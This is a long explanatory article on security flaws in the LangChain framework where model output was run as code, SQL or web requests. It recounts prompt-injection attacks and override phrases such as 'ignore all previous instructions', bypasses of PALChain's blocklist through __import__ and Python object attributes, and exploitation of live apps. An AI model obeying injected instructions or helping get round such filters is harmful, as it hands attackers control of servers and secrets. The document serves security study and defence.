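# Harrison Chase and LangChain's security vulnerabilities from LLM-driven code execution

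## The math component that ran whatever code the model wrote

LangChain is an open-source framework for connecting language models to data, tools and other software. Harrison Chase released it as a Python package in October 2022. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, recalled that there was "no grand plan" and no company. ChatGPT came out a month later, and by Chase's account LangChain quickly became the default way to build an application with a language model. Chase and Ankush Gola founded a company of the same name in early 2023, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026). By November 2026 investors valued the company at $3 billion. Its main business is now agents, programs in which a language model decides which actions to take and calls tools to carry them out. "The agent's behavior is the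 hard part to control," Chase told Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*.

One of LangChain's early control problems arose in LLMMathChain, a component much simpler than an agent. In LangChain, a chain is a ready-made component that puts user input into a prompt, sends the prompt to a model and acts on the reply. The danger depends almost entirely on what the chain does with the reply. If it only displays the reply, a bad one is an embarrassing sentence on a screen, but LLMMathChain ran the reply as a program.

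### From a question to a running program

This was a reasonable design because language models in 2022 were poor at arithmetic, which Python could do. A sample prompt in *LLM Math*, a page of LangChain's early documentation, opens with "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math". The chain therefore had the model write a short Python program and left the calculation to Python.

The documentation uses the example question "What is 13 raised to the .3432 power?" The chain inserted the question into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the user's words. The template gave the model a format to follow: a question, a block of Python, a block with the program's output, then the answer. The model wrote two lines of Python, one to load the math library and one to print the result. The chain stopped the model just before the output block because the model would otherwise have made up the output.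 It then checked that the reply began with the marker for Python code, removed the marker and passed the rest to exec, the Python function that runs a string as code. Python printed 2.4116004626599237, and the chain returned that number preceded by "Answer:".

The marker check covered only the format, and nothing checked what the program would do. A program run with exec has the same powers as the application that runs it, so it can read files, contact other machines or start other programs.

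*Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), written by a developer whose own project depended on LangChain, describes two risks. The model might write destructive code by mistake, or somebody might make it do so on purpose, which the developer considered far worse.

The deliberate version relies on prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a 2023 article from the NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, illustrates this with a shoe shop's chatbot. The developer's prompt restricts the bot to discussing shoes and tells it never to insult anyone. If a customer tells it to ignore all previous instructions and call the user a silly goose, it will very probably obey. That does little harm, but if the application passes the model's output to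 exec, the same technique gives the customer remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

NVIDIA's proof of concept against LLMMathChain was very simple. Instead of asking a math question, the attacker tells the model to "repeat the following code exactly" and supplies the code. In NVIDIA's test, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 repeated the code in the format the chain expected, and the chain ran it. NVIDIA's code only displayed the contents of a file, but the team noted that nearly any other Python program would have run too. Other models would probably need slightly different wording.

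The developer's mistake was to trust the model's output. A trust boundary is the line in a system beyond which data counts as safe, and NVIDIA's diagram of the chain marks both the expected boundary and the actual one. The expected boundary rests on what NVIDIA called a naive assumption, that the template will limit the model to writing code for math problems. Under that assumption, the user's question is suspect, but the model's reply counts as the application's own work. With prompt injection, however, whoever writes the question can also dictate the reply. LLMMathChain therefore needed a safeguard between the model's reply and exec, but it had none.

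### Two months of reports

According to NVIDIA, a third party reported the flaw to LangChain on 30 January 2023 in a public issue on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. Two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA had found the flaw independently. At the end of March it requested a CVE (a public identifier for a reported software vulnerability), citing the flaw's severity and the "lack of immediate mitigation by LangChain".

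MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), appeared on 5 April. It carries a severity score (CVSS) of 9.8 out of 10. The score comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the attack as easy to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by anyone else required. CISA's entry, dated February 2025, lists no exploitation of the flaw.

A score like that applies to the worst case, where strangers can type into a text box that feeds the component. A developer who ran LLMMathChain on a laptop and typed in their own questions had mainly the model's mistakes to worry about. NVIDIA wrote that the flaw affected only services using the specific chain, and that LangChain's chains appeared to be largely examples of what the core library could do. That is accurate, but anyone who had put the example into a product was still affected.

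The sources disagree about which versions were safe. MITRE lists the flaw in LangChain "through 0.0.131". NVIDIA wrote that LangChain had fixed the exploit as of version 0.0.141, while Safety, a commercial vulnerability database, lists the fix in 0.0.142. Most likely, 0.0.131 was roughly the current version when somebody filed the MITRE record, not the last vulnerable one. Anyone who inferred from the record that 0.0.132 was safe could have installed a version that still called exec. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) still incorrectly stated that no solution was available.

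### Replacing Python with a calculator

An early proposal, which was not the eventual solution, replaced exec with eval, a related Python function that evaluates a single expression and returns its value. This stopped some of the attacks in the original report, but an attacker could still write a single expression that ran a system command. Include Security, a firm that later reviewed the episode for the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, judged the proposal "almost as bad as the initial problem" in *Who's Verifying the Verifier*. Other developers had also objected at the time. They discussed a restricted form of Python and various kinds of sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials the code inside it can reach, but ran into practical difficulties.

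LangChain instead stopped asking the model for Python. The model now turns the question into a one-line mathematical expression, which the chain passes to numexpr, a library for fast numerical calculation. The chain supplies the constants pi and e and an empty list of global names, so the expression can refer to little else. NVIDIA's exploit fails against this version.

Restricting the model's code worked here because answering a math question doesn't require opening a file, so LangChain could remove almost all of Python without removing anything its users wanted. The same approach would not have protected other components, such as the agents that wrote Python to analyse tables of data with a library called pandas. Pandas can read and write files, so an attacker could still have done both even if the model had been limited to pandas.

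The fix was incomplete even for arithmetic, because numexpr itself passes its input to eval. GitHub user corgeman (2023) pointed this out on 7 July 2023 in *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input*, with a short example that ran a system command. LangChain's empty list of global names does not block this attack, because the example starts from an ordinary Python value and reaches the rest of the language through the internal attributes of Python objects. Numexpr's maintainer replied that people kept using the library to parse user input, which the maintainer thought had never been its purpose.

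Numexpr, which replaced exec, also led to a CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), published on 1 September, describes code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's evaluate function, again with a score of 9.8. NumExpr addressed this in version 2.8.5, which, according to its *Release Notes*, rejects expressions that contain double underscores, colons or semicolons and blocks nearly all attribute access. LangChain made numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308.

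One user got past the new filter with unusual Unicode letters that Python converts to plain ones, and others found that it rejected harmless column names and numbers in scientific notation. The maintainer revised the filter to catch the Unicode trick, then loosened the rules for ordinary names and numbers over two more releases, 2.8.6 and 2.8.7.

One participant in the discussion with corgeman argued that LangChain was the real vulnerability and that numexpr did not deserve the flag. This is partly right, because LangChain chose to feed the library text that strangers could influence. But two other developers wrote that they were surprised to learn numexpr used eval, and someone looking for a safe calculator could reasonably have expected a numerical library to evaluate only numbers. Narrowing the task to arithmetic was still the right idea, but it required an evaluator that could do only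 arithmetic, which numexpr was not until version 2.8.5.

In October 2023, about a month after the numexpr CVE, LangChain repeated the mistake by adding LLMSymbolicMathChain, a chain for symbolic mathematics. It passed the model's reply to a function in the algebra library SymPy that also uses eval. OSV's *CVE-2024-46946*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, also rates this flaw at 9.8. LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, the current reference page for the original component, marks it as deprecated and due for removal in version 2.0.0. The page recommends an agent with a calculator tool instead, and the sample calculator still calls numexpr.

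### The same flaw without Python

NVIDIA's article covers two more chains, neither of which runs Python. APIChain has a model write a request to a web service and then sends it. NVIDIA's team typed "NEW QUERY" with an instruction to fetch a different address, and the chain fetched that address instead of the one the developer had configured. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. It matters because the server sends the request and can often reach internal machines that an outsider cannot.

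SQLDatabaseChain turns a question in English into SQL, the language of database commands, and runs it. An attacker could make it run SQL of their choosing just by telling it to ignore all previous instructions. NVIDIA reported both flaws to LangChain on 20 April 2023 (they became CVE-2023-32786 and CVE-2023-32785) and found that both could still be exploited in version 0.0.193. NVIDIA published its findings with LangChain's approval, after LangChain had removed the affected chains from its core package.

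The calculator trick does not work for the database chain, which exists to run SQL that a model has written. A developer can instead run the queries from a database account with few permissions, which at least prevents an attacker from destroying data. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* suggests this, and advises anyone who puts such a chain into production to think of it as giving users direct access to the database. Pedro and colleagues (2025), at the University of Lisbon, have since catalogued variants of what they call prompt-to-SQL injection in web applications built on LangChain and on LlamaIndex, a similar framework.

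All three chains have the same structure. Each puts the user's input into a template and sends it to the model. It then turns the reply into a call to an outside service (a Python interpreter, a web address or a database), makes the call, and cleans up the result, often using the model again. An attacker who controls the model's reply can therefore control the call. The damage depends on what the service can do, so the chain that called a full Python interpreter was the worst of the three.

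### Instructions and data in one prompt

NVIDIA traced all of this to a single property of language models. Unlike ordinary secure software, they don't separate control (the instructions that determine what a program does) from data (the material it works on). With a database, for example, a programmer can fix the command in advance and send the user's input separately as a parameter, so the database treats even hostile input as a name or number, never as a command. In a prompt, the developer's template and the customer's question reach the model as one piece of text, so a sentence in the question can work as an instruction just as well as one in the template.

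Instead of suggesting a better template, NVIDIA therefore advised treating all model output as potentially malicious and as controlled by anyone who has gotten text into the prompt. Applications should inspect the output before using it, and should fix the form of any outside call in advance so that the model fills in only a few values of known types. The call itself should follow least privilege, meaning it gets only the permissions its task needs.

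NVIDIA added a stricter version of that last rule, under which each call should run with the lowest privilege held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt. Suppose an employee with payroll access asks a model to summarise a public web page and then look something up in the payroll database. The page's unknown author has contributed to the prompt but has no right to see the payroll, so the lookup should fail, even though the employee could have made it alone. NVIDIA accepted that this would rule out many convenient products, and advised developers to avoid connecting models to outside services at all where they reasonably could. A later NVIDIA article, *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, gives the starting point as "Assume prompt injection."

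## PALChain and the filters that failed to secure it

PALChain is a LangChain component that has a model answer a question by writing a Python program, then runs the program. It implements a method from the 2022 paper *Program-Aided Language Models*. As in LangChain's math component, Python does the arithmetic, but the model also turns the steps of a word problem into code.

*PAL*, a page of LangChain's early documentation, gives an example. It asks how many pets three people have in total if Jan has three times as many as Marcia, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Cindy has four. The model writes a function that sets Cindy's pets to 4, Marcia's to Cindy's plus 2, and Jan's to Marcia's times 3, then adds them up. The chain appends a line to print the result and runs the program, which gives 28. PALChain also has a second ready-made prompt, for questions about coloured objects.

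LangChain had secured its math component by replacing Python with a calculator, but that fix only worked for questions that fit into one expression. The pets question could be made to fit, but only by dropping the intermediate steps that are the point of the method. A question about which objects are left on a table may need lists, loops and conditions, which a calculator doesn't have. PALChain needed a general programming language, so LangChain had to find another way to keep the model's programs harmless.

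### One report, four CVEs

Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package* (2023), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, credits a GitHub user called Lyutoon with discovering the flaw. The bug report, issue 5872 in LangChain's repository, included a harmless demonstration, which *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* quotes. The prompt is a request to load Python's operating-system module, list the files in the current directory and then calculate 1+1. The model writes all three steps into its program, and PALChain runs them.

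This one report led to four CVEs: GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) on 3 July, Tenable's *CVE-2023-36188* (2023) on 6 July, GitLab's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) on 5 August, and *CVE-2023-38896* (2023), from the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), on 15 August. All four cite issue 5872 and carry a score of 9.8. They look like separate flaws partly because their descriptions name different versions of LangChain (originally 0.0.199 for the first, 0.0.64 for the second, and "0.0.194 and before" for the last).

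The two August records also list the product as "Harrison Chase langchain". The name most likely comes from the repository's old address under Chase's personal account, hwchase17, and is not evidence that Chase wrote PALChain.

Anyone who measures LangChain's security by counting critical CVEs therefore counts this flaw four times. Snyk warns that its entry is closely related to others. The duplication has also become harder to spot because, according to the change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023), an edit on 26 February 2024 replaced PALChain's name in that CVE's description with a general reference to Python code that uses os.system, exec or eval.

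The databases also list different versions for the fix. Snyk gives 0.0.236, as do GitLab for CVE-2023-36095 and Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to arbitrary code execution*, a copy of GitHub's advisory for CVE-2023-38896. For CVE-2023-36258, however, GitLab and OSV's *PYSEC-2023-98* (2023) both give 0.0.247. The two versions probably mark different changes. Both GitLab entries cite the two code changes that added a filter to PALChain, but the entry with the later version also cites a third, which most likely removed PALChain from the main package. Since the filter turned out to have holes, 0.0.247 was the safer version to upgrade to.

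### What the filter checked

The GitHub user BoazWasserman proposed the filter, and LangChain adopted a revised version in July 2023 in a commit titled *Some mitigations for RCE in PAL chain* (RCE stands for remote code execution). The filter checked the model's reply before it reached exec, a step the math component had lacked. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that prompt injections are generally difficult to tell from valid questions. PALChain inspects the resulting code rather than the question.

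The check starts by parsing the model's program into a syntax tree, a structure in which every import, assignment and function call has its own node. If the reply isn't valid Python, the chain refuses it. The check then looks for the function or variable that should hold the answer, and refuses any program containing an import statement, the usual way to load a module. It also compares the name of every function the program calls with a blocklist, which originally contained system, exec, execfile and eval. A program that passes all these checks gets ten seconds to run by default.

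Parsing the program is much better than searching its text. In LangChain's pets example, the model copied the whole question into the program as a description of the function. If a similar question had mentioned the solar system, a text search for "system" would have rejected the program, even though the syntax tree shows that the word is only part of a description.

This filter blocks the demonstration in issue 5872 for both its import statement and its call to system. Banning execfile, one of the four forbidden names, was useless because LangChain requires Python 3, which doesn't have that function.

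### Two ways around it

Unit 42 bypassed the filter with `__import__()`, a built-in Python function that loads a module by name. It does the same job as an import statement but appears in the syntax tree as an ordinary function call, so the import check missed it. It was also not one of the four names on the blocklist. The program could then load a module for starting other programs and use it to run system commands.

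The team told LangChain about the attack on 1 September 2023. The next day, LangChain put a warning on the download page of langchain-experimental, the separate package that by then contained PALChain. A later change lengthened the blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), dated 9 October, describes the attack as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258.

The version numbers in that record are inconsistent. Its description puts the flaw in versions before 0.0.306, which must refer to the main LangChain package, since langchain-experimental had only reached about 0.0.52 by the following February. It also lists langchain-experimental as affected up to 0.0.14 and offers no solution. Safety's *langchain_experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution via PALChain* (2023) gives version 0.0.24 as the fix. A developer who relied on GitLab alone would not have known that a fixed version existed.

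Somebody then found a way around the longer list. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444*, published on 26 February 2024, covers versions of langchain-experimental before 0.0.52. The attack uses the internal attributes of Python objects, as corgeman had already demonstrated against the numexpr calculator. Every value in Python, even a plain number, links to its type. Each type links to the more general types it derives from, and from those a program can reach many other types and eventually the built-in functions. The filter checked the names of functions when a program called them, so it did not detect a program following these links.

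LangChain responded by also forbidding the attributes anywhere in the program. Its current source code lists six function names and nine attributes. The Python community's advisory database did not add this second bypass until 29 June 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026).

### Why a list of forbidden names fails in Python

The filter examines a program before it runs, but what a name refers to in Python often depends on what happens during execution. Functions in Python are values, so a program can store a forbidden function under a new name, fetch it from inside another object, or assemble its name from fragments of text. The forbidden name may then never appear in the syntax tree as the name of a called function. Many libraries also load the operating-system module, and a program that can use such a library can sometimes reach the module through it.

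A blocklist is secure only if the defender thinks of every such route in advance, because an attacker needs just one. Each new version of PALChain's list dealt with the last reported attack. Every added name may also cause the filter to reject some legitimate program. For example, numexpr's own filter began refusing harmless column names.

Other frameworks had the same problem. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues tested PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables of data. Its developers had gone further than LangChain, restricting the keywords, functions and execution environment available to generated code. The researchers still escaped these restrictions through the internal attributes of Python objects. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex through a third-party library.

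PALChain's filter was still worth having as one layer among several. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* welcomed it as such in July 2023, before anyone had published a bypass, but noted that it did not fully fix the vulnerability. The filter catches system commands that the model generates by mistake, without any attacker. It also stops an attacker who copies the prompt from issue 5872 but doesn't know any Python tricks for evading the filter, and the time limit ends a program stuck in a loop. LangChain now states in its source code that these guardrails "will not deter sophisticated attackers" and do not replace a sandbox. The filter did most harm where people took it for a complete fix, and a database entry that lists 0.0.236 as the fixed version encourages that mistake.

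### From frameworks to live applications

Liu and colleagues looked for such flaws first in frameworks and then in live applications built on them. They built a tool, LLMSmith, that starts from dangerous functions such as exec and eval and follows the chain of calls backwards through a framework's code until it reaches something an application developer would use directly. In LangChain, for example, it traced exec back through a Python tool to a ready-made agent for questions about spreadsheet files. The researchers then checked by hand whether an attacker could trigger each chain of calls.

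Researchers found 51 chains of calls across 11 frameworks, including LangChain, LlamaIndex, PandasAI and MetaGPT, and 44 of the chains could lead to arbitrary code execution. The chains corresponded to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. Developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVEs. LangChain had five of the 20, more than any other framework. The agent program Auto-GPT had none, because it ran generated code in a separate container.

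The team tested LangChain 0.0.232, which predates the PALChain filter, so its finding that PALChain ran code "without checking" was accurate for that version but doesn't apply to later ones. The paper lists PALChain's CVE-2023-36095 among its authors' own discoveries. Lyutoon, who filed issue 5872, was probably one of those authors, since a copy of the paper is on Lyutoon's personal website. In the same list, a single identifier, CVE-2023-39659, covers three LangChain agents, so CVE counts can also be too low.

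For the second half of the study, the researchers collected 51 public web applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for code that used six of the vulnerable functions, including PALChain, and 27 by searching app directories and social networks for likely descriptions. They then sent each application a series of prompts. They first checked that it worked and could run code, in part by asking for the cryptographic hash of a random string, because a model can make up a plausible hash but can't get it right without running a program. Later prompts told the application to run a harmless system command, then to connect to the researchers' own machine, and finally to download a file that would give them lasting control of the server.

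The researchers succeeded against 17 of the 51. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed database commands. In 14 cases the researchers could take control of the server, and in four of those they could obtain full administrator rights. Seven of the 16 could be exploited with a plain request. Another seven needed wording that overrode the developer's instructions or the model's safety training. Only two needed Python tricks to get around restrictions on the code, so most of these developers had put few or no safeguards between the model's reply and the interpreter.

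The researchers looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, so their success rate of one in three does not estimate how many applications built on language models were vulnerable. They broke into 14 of the 24 applications whose source code they had seen use a vulnerable function, and 3 of the 27 others. Many of the 34 failures are also weak evidence of security, because 13 applications malfunctioned and ten could not run code at all. Only two resisted because of deliberate protection. They ran the generated program in the visitor's browser, so the attack never reached the server.

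The published framework totals differ from those in the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues, which reported seven CVEs and 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks. Liu and colleagues added five frameworks before the final version. Both versions give the same result for applications, 17 of 51, so that figure describes applications as they were in 2023.

### Separating the model's part from ordinary bugs

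Another weakness of broader counts of vulnerabilities in AI software is that most of the flaws they include have nothing to do with a model. Unit 42's report contains an example of each kind. Besides the PALChain bypass, which involves a model, it describes CVE-2023-46229, a flaw in a LangChain component that reads a website's site map and downloads every page listed there. An attacker could put the addresses of internal company pages in the site map, and the component would fetch them without the attacker having to influence a model.

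Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) built the LiLCVE dataset around this distinction in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components, and five security researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 116 met the study's criteria. The paper calls 41 of these LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities because the attack works only if a model does something, such as writing the malicious code or choosing a tool. The other 75 are conventional flaws in software that happens to include a model, for instance a file upload that lets an attacker write outside the intended folder.

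Of the 41 cases, 20 involved running generated code or expressions, seven involved generated database queries, seven involved actions by agents, and the remaining seven involved unsafe display or processing of the model's output. The researchers also merged records that pointed to the same GitHub issue or code change, so PALChain's four CVEs should count as one case.

Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 51.2% had a critical severity score, a larger share than in either comparison group. The size of the gap with conventional flaws in AI software is unclear because the paper gives it as 15.5% in the abstract and 28.8% in the main text.

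Ma and colleagues then had AI agents try to repair the flaws, using 20 combinations of agent and model. Success rates averaged 10.8% lower on vulnerabilities that involve a model than on other types. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the tests for blocking the attack or the tests for keeping the software working, but not both.

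## The move to langchain-experimental

In July 2023, while CVEs for PALChain were still appearing, LangChain set out a plan to remove it from the main package in GitHub discussion 8043, *LangChain Experimental, CVEs and Repo Restructure*. LangChain said the project had become hard to navigate and "more vulnerable to security issues", so it would split the project into several packages. The first, langchain-experimental, would hold the existing experimental code and every chain and agent that ran arbitrary SQL or Python. That would leave "a more lean core package with no security vulnerabilities". Contributors could also publish rough ideas there without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code.

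### What moved

In the commit *remove CVEs* (21 July 2023), Chase copied PALChain, SQLDatabaseChain and part of a function called load_prompt into the experimental code. Chase listed four entries from Snyk's vulnerability database that the move addressed, two of them about PALChain. The load_prompt function loads a saved prompt from a file, and it ran any Python the file contained, so that vulnerability didn't involve a model's output. LangChain's first migration guide told users who kept their prompts as JSON or YAML, which are plain data formats, that they didn't need to change anything.

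Despite the commit's title, Chase removed nothing that day. The old copies stayed in the main package for a week to give users time to switch to langchain-experimental, which LangChain had released as version 0.0.1 by 22 July. According to LangChain's commit log, Chase committed a change titled "remove code" on 28 July, about twelve hours after a colleague had prepared version 0.0.246 of the main package. The next release, 0.0.247, was therefore the first without the old copies, which is why GitLab lists it as the fix for CVE-2023-36258.

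LangChain had planned to move all chains and agents that ran arbitrary SQL or Python to langchain-experimental, but Chase's commit moved only code with a reported vulnerability. The agents that analyse tables with pandas stayed in the main package until later in 2023, even though they also passed generated Python to exec.

After the week ended, programs that used the old locations stopped working. One user building an SQL agent got an error when importing SQLDatabaseChain from the main package. Importing it from the new location, which a later version of LangChain's migration guide also gives, failed too. The user probably had not installed the new package, since upgrading langchain did not add it. A contributor reported errors from every command of Poetry, a tool for managing Python packages. According to LangChain's commit log, the import that LangChain recommended for the pandas agent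 when it moved also failed until a contributor fixed it.

LangChain had warned of "short term pains". The errors had some security value because they forced developers to notice that something had changed. But the error message gave only the name that Python couldn't find and didn't mention a vulnerability. The user with the SQL agent guessed that the reorganisation was the cause and asked for a workaround.

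### A model's mistake or an attack

LangChain (2023) explained the move to a wider audience on 31 July in a blog post, *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. The post is signed "The LangChain Team" and does not identify Chase as the author.

LangChain's account of the risk starts from the framework's purpose, which is to connect models to outside data and software. The danger is that a model may produce output that is unsafe to pass on, such as a request that deletes data or a program that deletes files. This can happen "naturally", because models make mistakes, or maliciously, through prompt injection. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* had drawn the same distinction three weeks earlier, but LangChain did not rank the two causes.

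The two causes need partly different defences. A filter like PALChain's works better against mistakes than against attackers. Restricting a component to trusted users keeps out most attackers but doesn't prevent mistakes. A sandbox limits the damage from both because it restricts what the code can do, whatever made it harmful.

LangChain wrote that it had started out as "highly experimental" and had included these components because they showed the most advanced uses of models at the time. It now wanted a robust core for production and a separate place to experiment quickly. It promised at least a week's notice before any further move that would break users' code. It also thanked Rich Harang and the NVIDIA team, along with Boaz Wasserman, who had proposed PALChain's filter.

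The split soon served its second aim, faster experiments. LangChain had admitted in the post that it was slow to accept experimental features. On 26 July, five days after the split began, it accepted a chain that had been proposed before the split. The chain was based on Tree of Thought, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. Chase raised the version number of langchain-experimental 17 minutes later. The package also received the flawed LLMSymbolicMathChain that October.

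### The same code in another package

Chase promised "zero changes to functionality" for the code that moved. This made migration easier, but anyone who followed the guide still had the same PALChain, with the same filter and the same privileges for the code it ran.

The move could even hide the flaw from vulnerability scanners, which commonly compare the names and versions of installed packages with databases of known flaws. A project that upgraded to langchain 0.0.247 no longer matched CVE-2023-36258, even if it installed langchain-experimental and kept using PALChain. The first CVE against the new package seems to have been the one for Unit 42's bypass, which GitLab published on 9 October, so scanners could have missed the flaw for about ten weeks.

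The separation did more for developers who never used these components. *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* describes an email alert about PALChain that was sent only because a private project depended on LangChain. If every LangChain user gets such alerts and most are unaffected, many will learn to ignore the alerts. After the split, an alert about langchain-experimental concerned only projects that had installed it. PALChain also no longer came with LangChain, so new users who wanted it had to install a second package.

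Developers also had to type the word "experimental", but that is a weak warning because it suggests that the code may change or break, not that a stranger could take over the server. The explicit warning on the package's download page came only after Unit 42 reported its bypass.

### Who is responsible when running code is the point

PALChain worked as designed when it ran the program from issue 5872, so on one view the fault lies with whoever connects such a component to a public text box. Python's exec function also runs the code it is given, and nobody files a CVE against Python for that. LangChain's maintainers also could not know whether a developer would use a component alone on a laptop or on a server with customer data.

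LangChain's documentation warned that the Python its pandas and CSV agents generated could be harmful. Several public projects on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstration apps, used the agents anyway. Their developers bear some of the responsibility, since they could have read the warning. The damage from an attack would have depended on what else each project's server could access.

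The same projects are also evidence against relying on warnings. A developer who wants a chatbot for spreadsheets will find a CSV agent, but can't tell from its name or a working demo that it runs generated programs with the application's full permissions. LangChain chose that default, although it could have run them in a separate container, as Auto-GPT did.

In LangChain's own response on 29 August 2023, *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, Gruevski (2023) argued that a proper sandbox has to work from outside the Python process that runs LangChain's code, so users must be responsible for setting it up. The technical point is sound, because generated code may be able to tamper with a sandbox that runs in the same process. But that doesn't make users responsible for the whole job. LangChain couldn't administer their servers, but it could have sent generated code to a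 container by default, or refused to run any until the developer supplied one.

Gruevski's change (#9938) added only text. In the notice for PALChain, Gruevski introduced the caveat about its guardrails that is still in the source code, and told developers not to use the chain on untrusted input, with elevated permissions, or without consulting their security team. Taken literally, the ban on untrusted input rules out using the chain in any public chatbot. CPAL, a related chain for questions about cause and effect, generates SQL, so Gruevski recommended giving it database credentials with few permissions in case the model wrote a command that deleted a table.

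The timing was good, since Unit 42 reported its bypass of PALChain's filter three days later. But the notices were in the source code's documentation and enforced nothing, so a developer who didn't read them would have noticed no difference.

### A switch that developers must turn on

In June 2024, LangChain began requiring developers to opt in before using several components that run generated code. Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* (#22860) added a setting called allow_dangerous_code to PALChain and to the agents for the data tools pandas, Spark and Xorbits. The setting is off by default, and trying to create one of these components while it is off raises an error that describes the danger and names the setting. Once a developer turns it on, the generated code runs with the same powers as before, because the change added no sandbox.

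The lack of such a switch in earlier versions received its own CVE. GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024), published on 16 June, and NVD's *CVE-2024-38459 Detail* report that versions of langchain-experimental before 0.0.61 provide access to a Python REPL, an interpreter that runs whatever code it receives, "without an opt-in step". Both attribute the flaw to an incomplete fix for the second PALChain bypass.

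The flaw described in CVE-2024-38459 is that the component ran the model's code without the developer's agreement, whereas the 2023 CVEs for PALChain treated running the code at all as the flaw. A developer who turns the setting on therefore accepts responsibility for what follows, at least formally.

That agreement may not mean much, because someone following a tutorial can copy the line without reading further, and the people who use the finished application never see it. The setting is probably most useful to a company's security team, which can search the code for "allow_dangerous_code" to find where developers have turned it on.

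LangChain has since stopped maintaining the package. The open-source tracking service ecosyste.ms listed the package's repository as archived in June 2026, with five security advisories and about 2.5 million downloads in the previous month. On the download page, LangChain wrote that the package was "being sunset" and that code without a security notice was not necessarily safe. Many of the downloads are probably automatic, but any project that still depends on the package may have to fix any new flaws itself.

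### Vulnerabilities in the core

New vulnerabilities soon appeared in the code that LangChain had not moved. It did not move LLMMathChain, presumably because it had already replaced exec with numexpr there. The CVE for numexpr's use of eval came a month after the "Goodbye CVEs" post.

GitHub's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026) describes another flaw, in the part of load_prompt that stayed behind. A saved prompt can refer to other files, and load_prompt didn't check where those files were. An attacker who could supply the prompt's settings could read certain text, JSON and YAML files elsewhere on the server, including files with cloud credentials. LangChain fixed this in March 2026 in version 1.2.22 of langchain-core, which was split from the main package after the 2023 move to hold the basic parts that other LangChain packages depend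 on. Langchain-core now rejects such file paths unless a developer turns on the allow_dangerous_paths setting.

CVE-2025-68664, which LangChain disclosed in December 2025, was more serious. It also affected langchain-core, in the code that turns objects, such as messages, into plain data to be stored or sent elsewhere, and later rebuilds them. LangChain keeps this data in dictionaries, which are collections of named values. If a dictionary contains the name "lc", LangChain's loading functions treat it as a saved LangChain object and rebuild it. Otherwise they leave it as ordinary data.

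This works only if ordinary data can't pass for a saved object. The saving functions, dumps and dumpd, should have escaped any ordinary dictionary containing "lc" by wrapping it to mark it as data, but they didn't. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker supplies a dictionary with the "lc" marker, the type "secret" and the name OPENAI_API_KEY. LangChain saves the dictionary as data, but replaces it with the server's actual key when reloading it.

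The attacker's dictionary can arrive in a model's reply. LangChain replies have extra fields for structured data, called additional_kwargs and response_metadata, and an attacker can influence their contents through prompt injection. Some LangChain features for streaming replies or storing message history save and reload these fields internally, so an application could be vulnerable even if its developer had never called the loading functions. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, counted 12 vulnerable uses listed in LangChain's advisory.

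An attacker who can see the reloaded data can read the secret directly. Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing any of the model's replies. LangChain allowed the loader to rebuild a connector class for Amazon's Bedrock model service, and this connector makes a web request as soon as a program creates it. The attacker could choose the address and have the server put a secret in the request. Cyata did not find a way to run code through the loading functions alone, but it found that these functions could rebuild a prompt template in the Jinja2 format, which can run Python if the application later fills in the template.

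Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025 and received $4,000, which the bug-bounty platform Huntr said would be the most LangChain had ever paid for a report. LangChain patched it in langchain-core 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. Besides adding the missing escape, the company stopped loading secrets from the server's environment by default, restricted which classes the loader can rebuild and blocked Jinja2 templates unless a developer allows them. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, slightly below the 9.8 for PALChain's CVEs.

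LangChain could not remove PALChain's central weakness without removing the component, because that weakness was also its purpose. By contrast, LangChain could fix the flaw that made it mistake a model's data for one of its own objects without taking away anything users needed. In a January 2026 article, Microsoft called this flaw a classic failure to separate data from control signals. NVIDIA had traced the 2023 flaws to the same failure inside the prompt. File formats, unlike prompts, have a reliable way to mark text as data only, but LangChain had failed to use it.

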